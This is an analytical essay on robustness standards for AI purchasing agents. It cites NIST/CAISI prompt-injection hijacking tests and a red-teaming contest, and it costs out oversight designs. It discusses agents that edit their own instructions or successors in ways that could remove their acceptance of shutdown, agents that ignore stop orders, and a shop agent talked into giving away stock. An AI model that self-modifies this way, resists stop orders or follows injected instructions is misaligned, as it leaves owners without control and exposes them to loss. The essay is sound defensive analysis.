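Successful institutions can also have exploitable preferences. Company boards that decide by majority vote are one example, and democracies are another, because their preferences can go in circles as governments change. One government might replace a planned bridge with a tunnel, the next might replace the tunnel with a ferry, and a third might go back to the bridge, with taxpayers paying cancellation fees each time. Yet companies survive fierce competition, and democracies survive rivalry with other states. Either they rarely lose much this way, or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

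These examples are less reassuring for a software agent. A board may meet once a month, and its directors can notice when they have already voted on a question. In the same month, an agent could accept thousands of offers from opponents who have practised on a copy of it.

### When opponents go looking for weaknesses

A weakness in an agent becomes a practical risk once someone has a reason to search for it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in which attackers hid instructions in data that an agent would read. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on new tasks. These attacks were designed for a simulated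 office but also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging, so an attacker may not need to know much about where an agent works.

Later models have the same problem to different degrees. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on the others, but the reverse wasn't true. An owner who tests an agent with attacks developed against a less robust model may therefore overestimate the agent's security.

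Still, opponents are unlikely to search for an attack if they don't expect to profit from it. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release is useful because it can make a successful attack take more effort than it is worth. Suppose an attack costs $2,000 to develop and then has a 10% chance of stealing $1,000 from each company it is used against. It would earn only $100 on average from one company, but $50,000 if 500 companies use the same agent. A company with little to lose may therefore be a likely target if many others use the same agent.

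Another worry is that an agent might not keep the weaknesses its owner has decided to accept. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to look for every vulnerability in their own design. An agent with fixed weights might still edit its stored instructions or help train its successor.

Removing a weakness has a drawback by the agent's own preferences, though. Suppose the traveller with circular preferences builds a successor that prefers San Jose to Berkeley. The successor might pay $50 to go from Berkeley to San Jose, although the traveller would rather stay in Berkeley for free. But that loss happens once, whereas a persistent taxi firm could exploit the circular preferences until it had taken everything the traveller has. An agent that expects to meet such a firm may well build the successor.

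The owner should therefore control any changes to the agent and retest its preferences afterwards. Otherwise, an agent trying to stop losing money might also remove the preference gaps that made it accept shutdown.

### Describing the attacker

"People" is too vague a class to test against, because it includes both a stranger with an email address and an employee with a password. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers more precisely by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems like language models, they list four goals, and the table applies these to a purchasing agent.

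| Attacker's goal | Example |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the service | A rival bidder floods the agent with messages until an auction closes |
| Make the system act against its purpose | A supplier hides an instruction in its catalogue to order twice as much |
| Obtain private information | A supplier gets the agent to reveal its owner's maximum price |
| Get round restrictions on use | An employee persuades the agent to order something the company bans |

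An attacker might be able to tamper with training data, send messages to the model, edit documents or web pages that it will read, or change the model itself. The attacker's knowledge can range from "white-box", where they know everything about the system, to "black-box", where they know almost nothing about the system and use it as an ordinary customer would. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but recommend white-box attacks for testing a system against the worst case.

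An owner could combine these to specify an adversary, such as a supplier that wants to be overpaid, can email the agent and edit its own catalogue, and knows which model the agent uses but not the agent's instructions. Testers can then play that supplier. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that keeps these categories and focuses on attacks on agents.

The specification should also include the number of attempts the attacker can make. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. The 80% rate suggests that some tasks were much harder than others, so an owner can't reliably calculate the effect of repeated attempts from an average and needs to test it.

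These methods are still developing. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public for ways to measure and improve the security of AI agents.

### Letting the possible loss decide

Vassilev and colleagues measure risk by how exposed a system is to an event and how severe the result would be. They don't say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application. Six security agencies from five countries give more definite advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access.

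They illustrate the danger with a fictional purchasing agent that has access to a company's payments, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action. An owner who had prepared only for dishonest suppliers would have chosen the wrong class of adversary.

The possible loss can determine the design. In a hypothetical case, a purchasing agent can spend $1,000 before someone checks the accounts and stops any fraud. A successful attack by a person or another AI system takes the full $1,000, while fast betting programs make $2 at a time from small errors in the agent's prices.

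| Adversary class | Attempts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time traders | 10,000 | 1% | $2 | $200 |
| People | 100 | 2% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| AI systems of similar ability | 1,000 | 0.3% | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Stronger future models | 5 | 20% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The traders make the most attempts and do the least damage. The owner can choose from three designs:

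- Basic: the agent has no extra protection, and six attacks a year succeed, not counting the traders.
- Checked: a newer model reviews each order, at a cost of $5,000 a year. It stops 80% of the successful attacks by people and similar AI systems, and half of those by stronger models, which leaves 1.5 a year.
- Approved: a person approves each order, which costs $40,000 a year in staff time and missed deals. This stops 95% of the successful attacks and leaves 0.3 a year.

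If a design costs *F* a year, and class *i* makes *n*ᵢ attempts with success rate *p*ᵢ and loss *ℓ*ᵢ, the average yearly cost is

$$F + \sum_i n_i\, p_i\, \ell_i$$

None of the designs affects the traders' $200. The total costs at different spending limits are:

| Spending limit | Basic | Checked | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $6,200 | $6,700 | $40,500 |
| $10,000 | $60,200 | $20,200 | $43,200 |
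| $50,000 | $300,200 | $80,200 | $55,200 |

The basic design is cheapest up to a limit of about $1,100, the checked design from there to about $29,200, and the approved design above that.

This assumes that opponents try equally hard whatever the limit is. If the number of attempts by people and AI systems rises in proportion to the limit, the approved design becomes cheapest at a limit of about $5,400. With a $10,000 limit, it would cost $70,200 a year, compared with $155,200 for the checked design. An owner who raises the limit without allowing for the extra attempts will choose a defence that is too weak.

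The figures for stronger future models are the least certain. If these models made 50 attempts a year instead of five, the checked design would cost less than the basic one even with a $1,000 limit ($11,200 compared with $15,200).

Now suppose the spending limit is still $1,000, but the agent can also read the company's secret recipe. One successful attack in 100 leaks the recipe, which costs the company $5 million and can't be undone. The average yearly cost rises to $306,200 for the basic design, $81,700 for the checked one and $55,500 for the approved one, so the approved design is now the cheapest.

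Even these averages may understate the problem if a leak would bankrupt the company, because it couldn't recover the money in later years. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 45% with the basic design and 3% with the approved one. The best solution is probably to stop giving the agent the recipe, which would make the basic design cheapest again.

CAISI similarly recommends looking at the test results for each task as well as the average, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still be the one that matters most. Its five hijacking tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom.

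### Separate standards for preferences, beliefs, bargaining and deference

One agent may need several standards, because an opponent who is dangerous to one of its functions may be harmless to another.

The owner can set a high standard for preferences without giving up much. An agent that remembers the options it has turned down can avoid ending up with something worse than one of them, even against a very clever trader. It may miss an occasional gain, but that is much less serious than a loss that someone can repeat. The owner should test the agent against persistent opponents, including some who try to talk it into changing its preferences halfway through.

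No agent could meet the same standard for its beliefs, so the owner can ask only that the agent's probabilities hold up against bettors with the same information and similar computing power. To protect the agent from better-informed bettors, the owner can limit the stakes and let it refuse bets.

In bargaining, the relevant opponents are mostly other AI agents, and the owner should expect some losses. If the agent in the example spends $500,000 a year, paying 1% too much costs $5,000, as much as the checking model costs. The checking model might approve all of those orders, so a better test is to compare the prices the agent gets with those another agent gets, and to repeat the comparison as new models come out.

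Deference needs the strictest controls on who can give which orders. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee doesn't. A test of the agent's preferences or bargaining wouldn't reveal this mistake. The agent's software has to check on every request whether that person may order the action, because permissions can change. NIST covers such questions in a separate series on agents' identity, authentication and authorisation, which includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

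### When the standard is too strong

A very strong standard can rule out the agents that are easiest to correct. Suppose a developer tests agents with the painting and violin offers, and penalises any agent that pays to swap back or misses the extra $50. An agent with incomplete preferences can pass by comparing whole plans. But training might more easily close the gap in its preferences, for instance by making it value the painting and the violin equally, which would also let it pass. If training closed its other gaps in the same way, the agent could lose the ones that made it accept shutdown.

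The argument that capable agents will become expected-utility maximisers depends on the assumption that they won't be vulnerable to sure losses. A developer who trains an agent to resist every conceivable sure loss helps make that assumption true.

Limiting what an agent can spend is often safer than perfecting its preferences. The coin-tossing agent that kept swapping between the painting and the violin lost $12.50 per offer on average, so it would reach a $1,000 limit after about 80 offers. An owner who can afford to lose $1,000 can leave the gaps in the agent's preferences.

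A standard can also make an agent too reluctant to obey stop orders. Suppose competitors trick an agent into 20 needless stops a year, at $500 each. If the owner counts only losses to competitors, ignoring stop orders appears to save $10,000 a year. But if the agent has a 1% chance each year of a serious malfunction that would cost $5 million if it ignored the order to stop, ignoring stop orders costs an average of $50,000 a year. The owner's tests should therefore treat ignoring a genuine stop order as a much worse failure than obeying a false one.

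A standard that is too weak can also make an agent harder to correct. Journalists persuaded Anthropic's shopkeeping agent to give away its stock, and a similar campaign might persuade an agent to ignore its operators. Even an owner who tolerates small trading losses should use the strongest attackers available to test whether the agent still stops when told to.
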